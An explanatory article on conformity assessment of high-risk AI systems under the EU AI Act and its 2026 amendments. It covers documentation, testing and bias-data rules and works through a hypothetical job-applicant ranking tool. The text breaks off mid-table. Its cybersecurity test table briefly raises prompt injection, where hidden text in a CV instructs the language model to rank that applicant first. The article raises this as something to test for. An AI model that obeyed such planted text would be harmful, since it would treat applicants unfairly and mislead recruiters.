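# Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: what is checked, when, and what evidence results

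## What conformity assessment is and which AI systems need it

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker of a product demonstrates that it meets the legal requirements for sale in the European Union. The EU has long required it for toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends it to some AI systems. Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system in the EU or puts one into service there, it must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among others.

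The Act puts this duty on the provider, which is the person or organisation that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system in its work is the deployer, which has its own duties.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), amended the Act. The Omnibus changed some of the rules on which systems count as high-risk and moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. As of December 2026, no provider has to carry out a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

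### How European product law works

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, which divides the work among legislators, standards bodies, manufacturers and public authorities. Legislators write only the "essential requirements", which are general goals that a product must meet. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no percentage. European standards organisations supply the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

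Providers don't have to follow harmonised standards, but doing so gives them a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. Once a standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to describe and justify its own solutions. If the standards bodies reject the Commission's request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption.

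The provider must then carry out a conformity assessment, which Article 3(20) defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's consolidated text of the amended Act). If the system fulfils them, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, any standards the provider used and the person signing, and includes a statement that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. By drawing it up, the provider assumes legal responsibility for compliance. The provider keeps the declaration available to authorities for ten years and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on products such as chargers and toys. A system delivered digitally can carry a digital CE marking if customers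 can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code.

Importers and distributors check that a high-risk system has the CE marking and the EU declaration of conformity before they pass it on. Public authorities inspect systems already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal.

This scheme suits AI less well than it suits lifts. A test rig can show whether a cable holds a given load. But the AI Act's requirements also protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and somebody has to decide how large a difference in treatment between groups of people is too large. The legislators set no figure, which leaves a great deal to the standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its author has since updated.

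### The requirements in Articles 9 to 15

Seven articles contain what the provider has to demonstrate:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them to an acceptable level, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
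- **Article 11, technical documentation:** the provider writes a file that demonstrates compliance before release, and keeps it up to date.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime.
- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers must receive instructions that let them interpret the output and know the system's limits.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to monitor the system in use, override its output and stop it.
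- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout its life.

Article 8 ties all of these requirements to the system's intended purpose, the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same text-reading software may therefore need different levels of accuracy for sorting invoices and for sorting people.

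### Which systems are high-risk

Intended purpose also determines whether the requirements apply, because a system is classified as high-risk based on what the provider intends it to do, regardless of its size or technical sophistication. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk through its connection to regulated products or because its intended use is on a list of sensitive uses.

**AI in regulated products (Article 6(1) and Annex I).** An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product, meaning one by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

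Section A of Annex I lists laws on toys, boats, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and a few other goods. The Act's requirements apply directly to AI in those products. Section B lists laws on vehicles, aircraft, marine equipment and railways, where the requirements apply only once the EU writes them into the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so an AI safety component in an industrial robot will be regulated under machinery law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law in time for 2 August 2028.

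The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". The old definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but did not define "safety function". Under the amended Article 3(14), a component has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. This would ordinarily exclude software that dispatches lift cars to shorten waiting times.

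Article 6(1b) limits this narrowing by keeping in every system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A lift's dispatching software is therefore a safety component if a fault in it could open the doors onto an empty shaft, even if its maker did not intend it as one. Under a third addition, AI in a product does not become high-risk if the law requires outside assessment of that product only because of an issue, such as radio interference, that does not endanger anyone's health or safety.

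**Sensitive uses (Article 6(2) and Annex III).** Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are fairly specific. For example, Annex III includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud.

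Article 6(3) provides an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including those that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
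- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automated processing of their personal data, never qualifies for the exemption. The provider judges whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to authorities on request, but the Act provides for no advance check of that judgment. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but cut two items from the information the provider must enter.

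The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and opened a consultation until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*; the Act's deadline for guidelines was 2 February. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best available indication of which systems the Commission considers high-risk. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists some of the draft's examples of exempt work: classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations, provided the system does not assess the individual case. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation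 goes beyond preparatory work, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the draft.

### An example: a tool that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical software company sells a recruitment tool built on a large language model that it buys from another firm. The tool's intended purpose is to rank applicants for advertised office and retail jobs. It scores each application against the job description and gives the recruiter an ordered list with a short reason for each score. The recruiter decides whom to interview. The users are personnel staff at private companies and some public bodies in several EU countries. The people affected are the applicants, who never see the tool. The input is text from CVs, application forms and the job description, with no photographs, voice or video. The company has trained the language model further on past applications to its customers and the recruiters'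 decisions about whom to interview, setting some of those applications aside for testing. It has no access to the other firm's original training data.

This tool is high-risk because Annex III, point 4(a), covers AI for the recruitment or selection of people, in particular for analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Under the draft guidelines, it stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the actual decision, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, as Finn (2026) explains in *EU AI Act*. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise reads the draft as covering tools that materially influence an employment decision even if a person makes it. Splitting the tool into a CV reader and a separate scorer would not change its classification either, because the draft treats several systems as one where their joint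 output materially influences a decision about an individual (Finn, 2026).

All of that relies on a draft, but the outcome follows from the Act itself, which excludes systems that profile people from the exemption. Scoring people's suitability for a job from their personal data is profiling.

The software company is the provider because it markets the tool under its own name. It therefore has to demonstrate the conformity of a system whose largest component it did not make and cannot fully inspect. Article 25(4) requires the company and the seller of the language model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. The Omnibus made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. Firms that publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duty, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model, such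 as a large language model.

### Licences, certificates, impact assessments and inspections

Several other checks look like conformity assessment and differ from it in who acts, when, or on what.

The recruitment tool does not need authorisation from a public authority before it is sold, as a new medicine does. Its provider assesses the tool, signs the declaration and starts selling. For some other systems an independent "notified body" takes part, but the provider still signs the declaration and remains responsible. Article 46 provides something close to a licence, but only as an exception. For reasons such as public security or the protection of life, an authority may allow a specific system onto its national market for a limited period while the assessment is still under way.

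A company can also buy a voluntary certificate for its AI at any time, against criteria it agrees with the certifier. This does not replace the compulsory assessment, which checks the system against Articles 9 to 15. Under Article 42, however, authorities presume that a system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

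Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using an Annex III system. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, what harm they risk, who will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A city council that buys the recruitment tool would have to do this, but a supermarket chain would not. For most private employers, therefore, only the provider's conformity assessment takes place of the two assessments.

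After conformity assessment, products on sale are policed by a public body called a market surveillance authority. It can demand full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. It can also obtain the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other ways of testing or found them insufficient. For the recruitment tool, this would normally be a national authority. The Commission's AI Office takes the role instead when the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, with some exceptions, and when the AI is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

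### When the duties begin

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the Omnibus |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes the Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Annex I systems (originally 2 August 2027) |

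The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems and took effect six days before they would have started. According to its Recital 2, the standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were the national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment, and these delays made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Recital 40 adds that common specifications and other guidance were also late. The Omnibus left the substance of Articles 9 to 15 almost unchanged. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

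Article 43, which sets out the assessment procedures, has no practical effect yet, even though the Omnibus did not postpone the part of the chapter that contains it. This is because the classification rules in Article 6 and the provider's duty to put its system through an assessment, in Article 16(f), do not apply yet. Providers may rehearse the procedure now. Product laws with their own assessments, such as the one on medical devices, still apply to products that contain AI.

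Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems already on the market when the duties begin only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, once a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before that date, it may keep selling units without an assessment as long as the design stays the same. If the software company sells its first copy of the recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely, but if the first sale is in January 2028, the tool needs an assessment beforehand.

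This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline. The advantage lasts only until the product's design changes significantly, and AI products seldom stay the same for long. Replacing the language model underneath the recruitment tool, for example, would probably count as a significant change and bring in all the duties at once. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

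## The technical documentation a provider must write

The technical documentation that Article 11 requires shows how a system meets each requirement. It must give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check compliance, in a clear and comprehensive form. For AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, the provider writes a single file that covers both the AI Act and the law that applies to the product. Importers must verify that the documentation exists. The provider keeps it for the authorities and doesn't have to publish it.

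Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The Omnibus did not change the list, but the Commission may amend it to keep up with technical progress.

### What Annex IV requires

Annex IV has nine points in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. The second has eight parts, which makes sixteen entries in all. The entries consist of descriptions, measurements and reasoned judgements, although Annex IV does not label them this way and several mix the types. An assessor can compare a description with the system and repeat a measurement, but can only examine the argument and facts behind a judgement.

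| Point | What the provider writes down | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description: intended purpose, version, the hardware and software it works with, forms in which it is on sale, user interface, instructions for use | Description |
| 2(a) | Development methods and steps, including any pre-trained components from other firms | Description |
| 2(b) | Design: general logic, main choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, expected output, trade-offs | Description and judgement |
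| 2(c) | Architecture and computing resources | Description, with figures for computing |
| 2(d) | Data sets: origin, scope, main characteristics, selection, labelling, cleaning | Description |
| 2(e) | The human oversight that the system needs | Judgement |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant | Description and judgement |
| 2(g) | Validation and testing: procedures, data, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, test logs, signed reports | Measurement |
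| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Description |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable harms, oversight measures, input data | Measurement and judgement |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit this system | Judgement |
| 5 | The risk management system under Article 9 | Description and judgement |
| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's lifecycle | Description |
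| 7 | Harmonised standards applied or, without them, the provider's own solutions | Description |
| 8 | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity | A signed legal statement |
| 9 | The system for monitoring performance after release, with the monitoring plan | Description |

Most of the file is description. Only points 2(g) and 3 of Annex IV require test results, and the annex sets no threshold for them.

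Point 1 identifies the product the file covers. The version number matters because software changes often and an assessor needs to know which release was tested. Point 1 also includes the instructions for use, which must declare the system's accuracy, so an assessor can compare the figure given to customers with the one in the test reports.

Point 2(b) is probably the hardest entry to write well. The provider has to explain its main design choices, including its assumptions about the people customers will use the system on. It must also record any trade-off it made to comply. For example, removing postcodes from the recruitment tool's data might reduce indirect discrimination but make the tool somewhat less accurate.

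Apart from the declaration, the test reports under point 2(g) are the only documents on the list that must carry a date and a signature. The date shows whether a test came before the release, and the signature ties the result to a responsible person. Point 2(h), by contrast, briefly mentions the cybersecurity measures in place but not evidence that they work.

Under point 4, the provider must justify its choice of metric. A system can score well on a measure that has little to do with its purpose. For example, if the recruitment company reports how often its tool agrees with past recruiters, it needs to explain why imitating those recruiters is a reasonable way to rank applicants.

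Point 7 will be short for a provider that follows harmonised standards. Other providers have to describe their own solutions in detail, and many would currently have to do so because most of the standards have yet to appear. Point 8 has to come last because the provider signs the declaration only after using the rest of the file to assess the system.

The list is a minimum, and Article 11 requires the file as a whole to demonstrate compliance, so a provider could complete all sixteen entries and still fall short. For example, no entry deals directly with the automatic event logs that Article 12 requires. A provider that applies no harmonised standards has to cover these logs under point 7, but one that applies a standard could overlook them if it worked only from the list.

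### Five entries for the recruitment tool

Annex IV does not specify how detailed an entry must be. The following entries for the hypothetical recruitment tool, with invented figures, show how much difference the level of detail makes.

**What the tool optimises for (point 2(b))**

- *Weak:* The tool uses advanced AI to find the best candidates for every job.
- *Adequate:* The score estimates how likely a recruiter is to invite the applicant to an interview. It does not estimate performance in the job, because only 3 of the company's 35 customers could supply staff appraisals, and those cover only people they hired. The company removes names, postcodes and dates of birth before scoring. This lowered the main accuracy figure under point 3 from 80% to 78%.

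An assessor could not disprove anything in the weak version. The adequate version shows that the tool copies past recruiters, including any prejudices they had, so the assessor can check under point 5 whether the company treated this as a risk. The assessor can also ask for the results of the run that produced the 80%.

**Training data (point 2(d))**

- *Weak:* The company trained the tool on a large and diverse set of real applications.
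- *Adequate:* The company trained the language model further on 180,000 applications that its customers received between January 2023 and June 2027. Of these, 74% came from Germany and Austria, and 22% were for retail jobs. The label on each application is the recruiter's decision whether to interview. The company deleted 9,400 duplicates and 3,100 applications with no recorded decision, and kept another 12,000 applications for testing. It has not seen the data on which the maker of the language model trained it.

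Here an assessor can count the records, repeat the search for duplicates and compare the countries the data come from with those where the company sells the tool. Article 10 requires data that suit the geographical setting of use. If the company has customers in Portugal, it needs to explain why data mostly from Germany and Austria are good enough for use there.

**Human oversight (point 2(e))**

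- *Weak:* A recruiter always takes the final decision.
- *Adequate:* Recruiters tend to accept the top of the list. In a trial, 24 recruiters each filled four vacancies with the tool, and for 81 of the 96 vacancies they interviewed only people from the first page. The tool now shows five randomly chosen applications from further down before a recruiter can close the shortlist. In a second trial of the same size, the number fell to 58. Recruiters can also switch off the ranking and sort applications by date.

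The weak version may well be true, but a recruiter who approves every ranking also takes the final decision, and Article 14 expressly covers people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. With the adequate version, an assessor can open the interface to check whether the five extra applications appear, read the trial records and decide whether 58 out of 96 is still too many.

**Accuracy and limits (point 3)**

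- *Weak:* The tool is 95% accurate and free of bias.
- *Adequate:* Recruiters had interviewed 2,400 of the 12,000 people in the test set. The tool placed 78% of those 2,400 in the top quarter of the list for their vacancy. The figure was 79% for men and 77% for women, but 61% for the 310 people with a career break of more than two years. The instructions tell recruiters to read applications with long breaks themselves.

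"95% accurate" has no meaning until the provider says what it counted. An assessor can recalculate the other figures from the test log. Those figures also show a problem with how the tool treats people who take long career breaks, who are often parents, carers or people who have been ill. An entry can therefore be adequate as documentation and still lead an assessor to conclude that the tool does not comply.

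**Planned changes (point 2(f))**

- *Weak:* The company updates the tool regularly to improve it.
- *Adequate:* Twice a year, the company will train the tool on new applications from the same countries and for the same kinds of job. It will release the new version only if no figure under point 3 falls by more than two percentage points on the same test set. The plan does not cover a different language model, new countries or video interviews.

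An assessor can check each later release against these limits. The entry also has legal consequences, because a change the provider did not plan for in the original assessment may count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment.

### What the provider cannot know about a model it buys

In its entry on training data, the company acknowledges that it can describe its own 180,000 applications but not the far larger body of text the language model was first trained on, which only the model's maker has seen. Any bias the model picked up from that text could affect the ranking.

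Annex IV allows for components from other firms. Point 2(a) requires the provider to explain how it used, integrated or modified them, and point 2(d) applies "where relevant". The reach of the data rules in Article 10 is less clear. The Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system by fitting its learnable parameters. Read literally, that could include everything the language model learned from before the company bought it, and the company would have to vouch for data it cannot inspect. A narrower reading makes the company responsible only for the data it used itself.

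Article 53(1)(b) requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems on them, and Annex XII lists its minimum contents. Annex XI lists a fuller set, which is only for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities.

| Subject | What the recruitment company receives (Annex XII) | What only authorities can obtain (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Type and origin of the data, methods of curating them | Number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how the maker obtained and selected them, methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases |
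| Training process | No required information | Training methods, main design choices and assumptions, what the model optimises for |
| Computing | No required information | Computing resources, training time, energy use |
| Evaluation | No required information | Evaluation results and adversarial tests, for models with systemic risk |

The company also receives the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, licence and maximum input size. The maker does not have to share its methods for detecting bias, which are probably the most useful item in the table for a firm worried about discrimination. A national authority that inspects the recruitment tool could therefore know more about the language model than the company that signed the declaration of conformity.

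In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for a tool much like the hypothetical one. They argue that the company that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for it, while the model's maker has the technical knowledge and most of the bargaining power. They call Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI, which is right about training data but slightly overstated, since maximum input size, for example, appears only in Annex XII. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form that covers intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. The researchers think the form leaves the gap largely open, because the code is voluntary and adds little to what the two annexes already require.

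The Act relies mainly on a written agreement between the provider and its supplier to get the provider the information and help it needs (Article 25(4)). The amended text that the European Union published in July 2026 lists AI models among the supplies this agreement covers. The agreement must enable the provider to "fully comply" with the Act, which could require much more than Annex XII. But the Act leaves the two parties to negotiate the content, and a small software company has little leverage over a large AI laboratory. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts. Punzi and colleagues report that it has not published any, although other bodies have drafted sample clauses, including a 2023 set for public buyers.

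**Cooperation with a new provider (Article 25(2)).** Someone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. If a supermarket chain buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants, for example, the chain takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider, and the seller stops being the provider of that system. Under the amended text, the seller must still cooperate closely with the chain. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Breaches are now punishable by a fine, as are breaches of Article 25(4).

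However, the seller can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one, which takes only a sentence in the terms of sale. Neither Article 25(4) nor the trade secrets clause in Article 25(5) contains such an exception, although a supplier can refuse to sign a contract that would reveal its trade secrets.

No one yet knows how much missing information an assessor will accept. A provider might record what the supplier disclosed, list what the supplier withheld, and test the finished system for harms that the missing information might have revealed. No authority or court has had to decide whether that is enough under Article 10, because the duties have not begun. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25, and the Commission text *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with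 clear guidelines* includes responsibilities along the AI value chain among their subjects.

Testing can make up for some of the missing information. Punzi and colleagues suggest submitting made-up applications from people with different backgrounds and comparing their scores, or removing one item from a CV to see how the score changes. Both methods work on a closed model, which the company can use only by sending it text. With an open model, whose internal parameters are available, the company can also analyse which features of an application drive the score. None of these methods shows what data the model was trained on, but that matters less to applicants than how the tool behaves.

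### Two tools for preparing the file

Researchers have begun to build aids for this work, and two projects from 2026 give some idea of its scale.

The recruitment study's main product is a set of 488 questions to help developers gather evidence for Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV. Researchers from three universities in Pisa and staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, including its compliance and software teams, split these provisions into 94 checklist items and wrote between 1 and 22 questions for each. The questions concern an abstract system that extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form that a computer can compare, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist for a recruiter. The system uses another firm's language model without further training.

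One question is about the assumptions developers make about which features of a candidate predict job performance. As evidence, the researchers suggest the instructions given to the language model, the views of experts in the field and the tests that remove items from a CV. Another question is about failures in systems the tool depends on, such as a language model whose maker updates it without warning. A developer could answer this by documenting its version control, fallback arrangements and monitoring for unusual output.

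The researchers have not yet tried the questions on users or on a working recruitment system, so it isn't known how long answering all 488 takes or whether the answers lead to a better file. Neither job applicants nor civil society groups took part in the design. The questions also follow the Act as it stood before the Omnibus. One refers to Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, which the Omnibus replaced with Article 4a. The published questions on data concentrate on testing data, so the hypothetical company, which trains its model further, would need additional questions about its training data.

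*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) presents TERE4AI, an open-source tool that works from documentation developers have already written. The tool contains the amended Act as a network of linked provisions. It reads a system's documentation, but not its code, and uses a language model to propose facts about the system, each with a supporting quotation. A person can correct these facts. Fixed rules then derive the risk level, and the language model writes requirements for that system, each with a reference to the provisions it is based on.

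The researchers collected 128 public AI projects from GitHub. Ten met their criteria, which included documentation that states the facts needed to decide the risk level. They selected three of these and dropped one because journalists had written its documentation. The remaining two were a tool that ranks CVs and a tool that marks out organs and other structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics. On 4 November 2026, TERE4AI produced 126 requirements for the CV tool and 124 for the medical scan tool.

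Five experts in AI ethics, none of them lawyers, rated a random sample of 37 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 on scales from 1 to 5. A majority scored all 37 at 4 or 5 for correctness and for completeness, and 35 for clarity. A majority also considered 36 specific to the system. However, almost every score was high, so the ratings do not separate good requirements from mediocre ones, and the researchers did not compare TERE4AI with any other method. The experts judged each requirement against the provisions that the tool cited, so they would not have noticed a provision it had missed. The researchers left a sixth expert out of the main figures for returning only part of the ratings. That expert scored 9 of 17 requirements below 4 for clarity.

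TERE4AI looks for 44 facts that help determine the risk level. It found no value for 38 of them in the CV tool's files and 39 in the scan tool's, even though the researchers had chosen these projects partly for their informative documentation. These counts do not measure how complete an Annex IV file would be, because some of the 44 facts concern practices that the Act prohibits, and few developers would think to write that their CV tool does not engage in them.

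Neither project examined the documentation of commercial high-risk products. Such products are often proprietary, as Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues note, so researchers cannot access their files. Providers are also not yet required to have an Annex IV file.

### The simplified form for smaller firms

A file of this size burdens small companies most. Under the amended Article 11(1), small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as medium-sized enterprises but with fewer than 750 employees and within certain financial limits.

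The Commission must create a form for the purpose, and notified bodies must accept it. The Omnibus sets no deadline, and as of December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have issued the form. A firm that chooses the simplified route must use the official form, so until it comes out, small firms that want to prepare early have to work from the full list in Annex IV.

The form may save small firms less work than they hope. Article 11 simplifies how they present the information, but the file must still show compliance with the same requirements. If the recruitment company has 40 employees, it still has to run the tests, though it may be able to describe the results more briefly.

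The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan under point 9 by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. Providers may use the template or write their own plan.

### Keeping the file for ten years

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same applies to the declaration of conformity, the documents on the provider's quality management system and any decisions by a notified body. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who holds a copy of the technical documentation for the same period. Financial institutions keep the technical documentation with the records that financial law already requires. Each member state sets its own rules for keeping the documents available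 to authorities if a provider goes bankrupt or closes down.

The ten years run from the system's release, even if customers use it for longer. Article 18 requires the provider to keep only documents, not the training and test data or earlier versions of the model. Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for keeping the event logs that a system generates in use, unless other law provides otherwise. If a rejected applicant's complaint reaches an authority in the fifth year, the authority can read how the company tested the recruitment tool, but may no longer be able to repeat the test or find out how the tool scored that applicant.

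## The tests a provider must run

Article 9(6) requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it in order to find the most suitable measures against its risks. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the other requirements for high-risk systems. These include effective human oversight (Article 14) and an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15). The provider must test for both under Article 9, although Articles 14 and 15 do not themselves require tests.

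The provider must test the system before release, and also during development where appropriate. It may also test in real-world conditions, under separate rules. Before testing, it must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose (Article 9(8)).

| Subject | What the provider has to establish | Example for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk measures (Article 9) | The measures reduce the risks to an acceptable level | Do recruiters look beyond the first page once the tool shows them five extra applications? |
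| Data (Article 10) | The data are representative, and the provider has examined them for bias | Does the test set include enough applicants from each country where the company sells the tool? |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The system is right often enough for its purpose | How many of the people recruiters interviewed does the tool rank near the top? |
| Robustness (Article 15) | The system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies | Does a score change if the CV has a different layout or a typing error? |
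| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Outsiders cannot manipulate the system | Can hidden text in a CV instruct the language model to rank that applicant first? |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can understand, override and stop the system | Do recruiters notice a bad ranking? |

The data rules cover the test set as well as the training data. Article 10(3) requires both to have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom customers will use the system. If a test set has hardly any older applicants, the provider cannot use it to find out how the system treats them.

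Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It is debatable whether the recruitment company's twice-yearly retraining counts as continued learning, but it raises the same problem. At each retraining, the tool learns from recruiters' decisions that it has already influenced, because applicants it ranked low got few interviews. A test against these new decisions could show growing agreement with recruiters even if the ranking had not improved.

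Under an existing rule that the Omnibus adds to the AI Act, a system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This applies only as far as the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements, so the recruitment company would need to check whether its declaration covers attacks such as hidden instructions in a CV.

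### No numerical thresholds

None of these articles sets a numerical performance requirement. The closest is Article 14(5), which requires two people to separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

The provider therefore chooses the metric, sets the threshold and usually runs the test. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until the missing standards are published, providers have little other guidance. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), which examines tools that help companies work out their duties, found that only four of them covered Article 15. It cites research on the difficulty of turning legal requirements into testable technical criteria.

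The term "probabilistic threshold" is open to interpretation because it is not in the list of definitions in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. It could mean a limit on how often something may happen, such as an error rate of at most 5%. On a second, stricter reading, the provider must also state how certain it needs to be that the system stays within the limit. If the test set is small, a system can pass on the first reading but fail on the second.

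### Bias tests that need sensitive data

To compare how a system treats two groups, a provider has to know who belongs to each. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the recruitment company can compare men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to compare people by ethnic origin or disability.

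Article 4a provides one. A provider may process special categories of data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- the provider limits re-use and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised staff have access, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
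- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

The recruitment company would therefore have to consider made-up applications, which Punzi and colleagues suggest for testing, before it collected anyone's ethnic origin.

Because the data must be deleted, neither the company nor an authority can rerun the test later, so the test report should contain the full counts for each group. The ban on access by other parties also makes it difficult to hire an outside firm for the work.

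The amended text that the European Union published in July 2026 extends the exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. An employer could use the exception to check how the recruitment tool treats its applicants. Under Recital 9, providers can already rely on the exception to prepare for the high-risk duties.

### Controls and tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. It sorts the requirements into eleven groups. Seven follow the principles in the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper splits the groups into 48 smaller requirements and assigns 66 methods to them, from sources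 including international standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and scientific papers.

Each method is classified as a control or a test. A control checks a process, for example whether the provider has assigned responsibilities or keeps versions of its documents. A test measures how the system behaves under specified conditions. Each method also has one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the provider's processes and the final product.

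The researchers' tables contain 53 controls and 13 tests:

| Requirement group | Controls | Tests | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 | |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 | Extreme loads, changes in the data, deliberate faults, simulated attacks, confidence scores |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 | Encryption |
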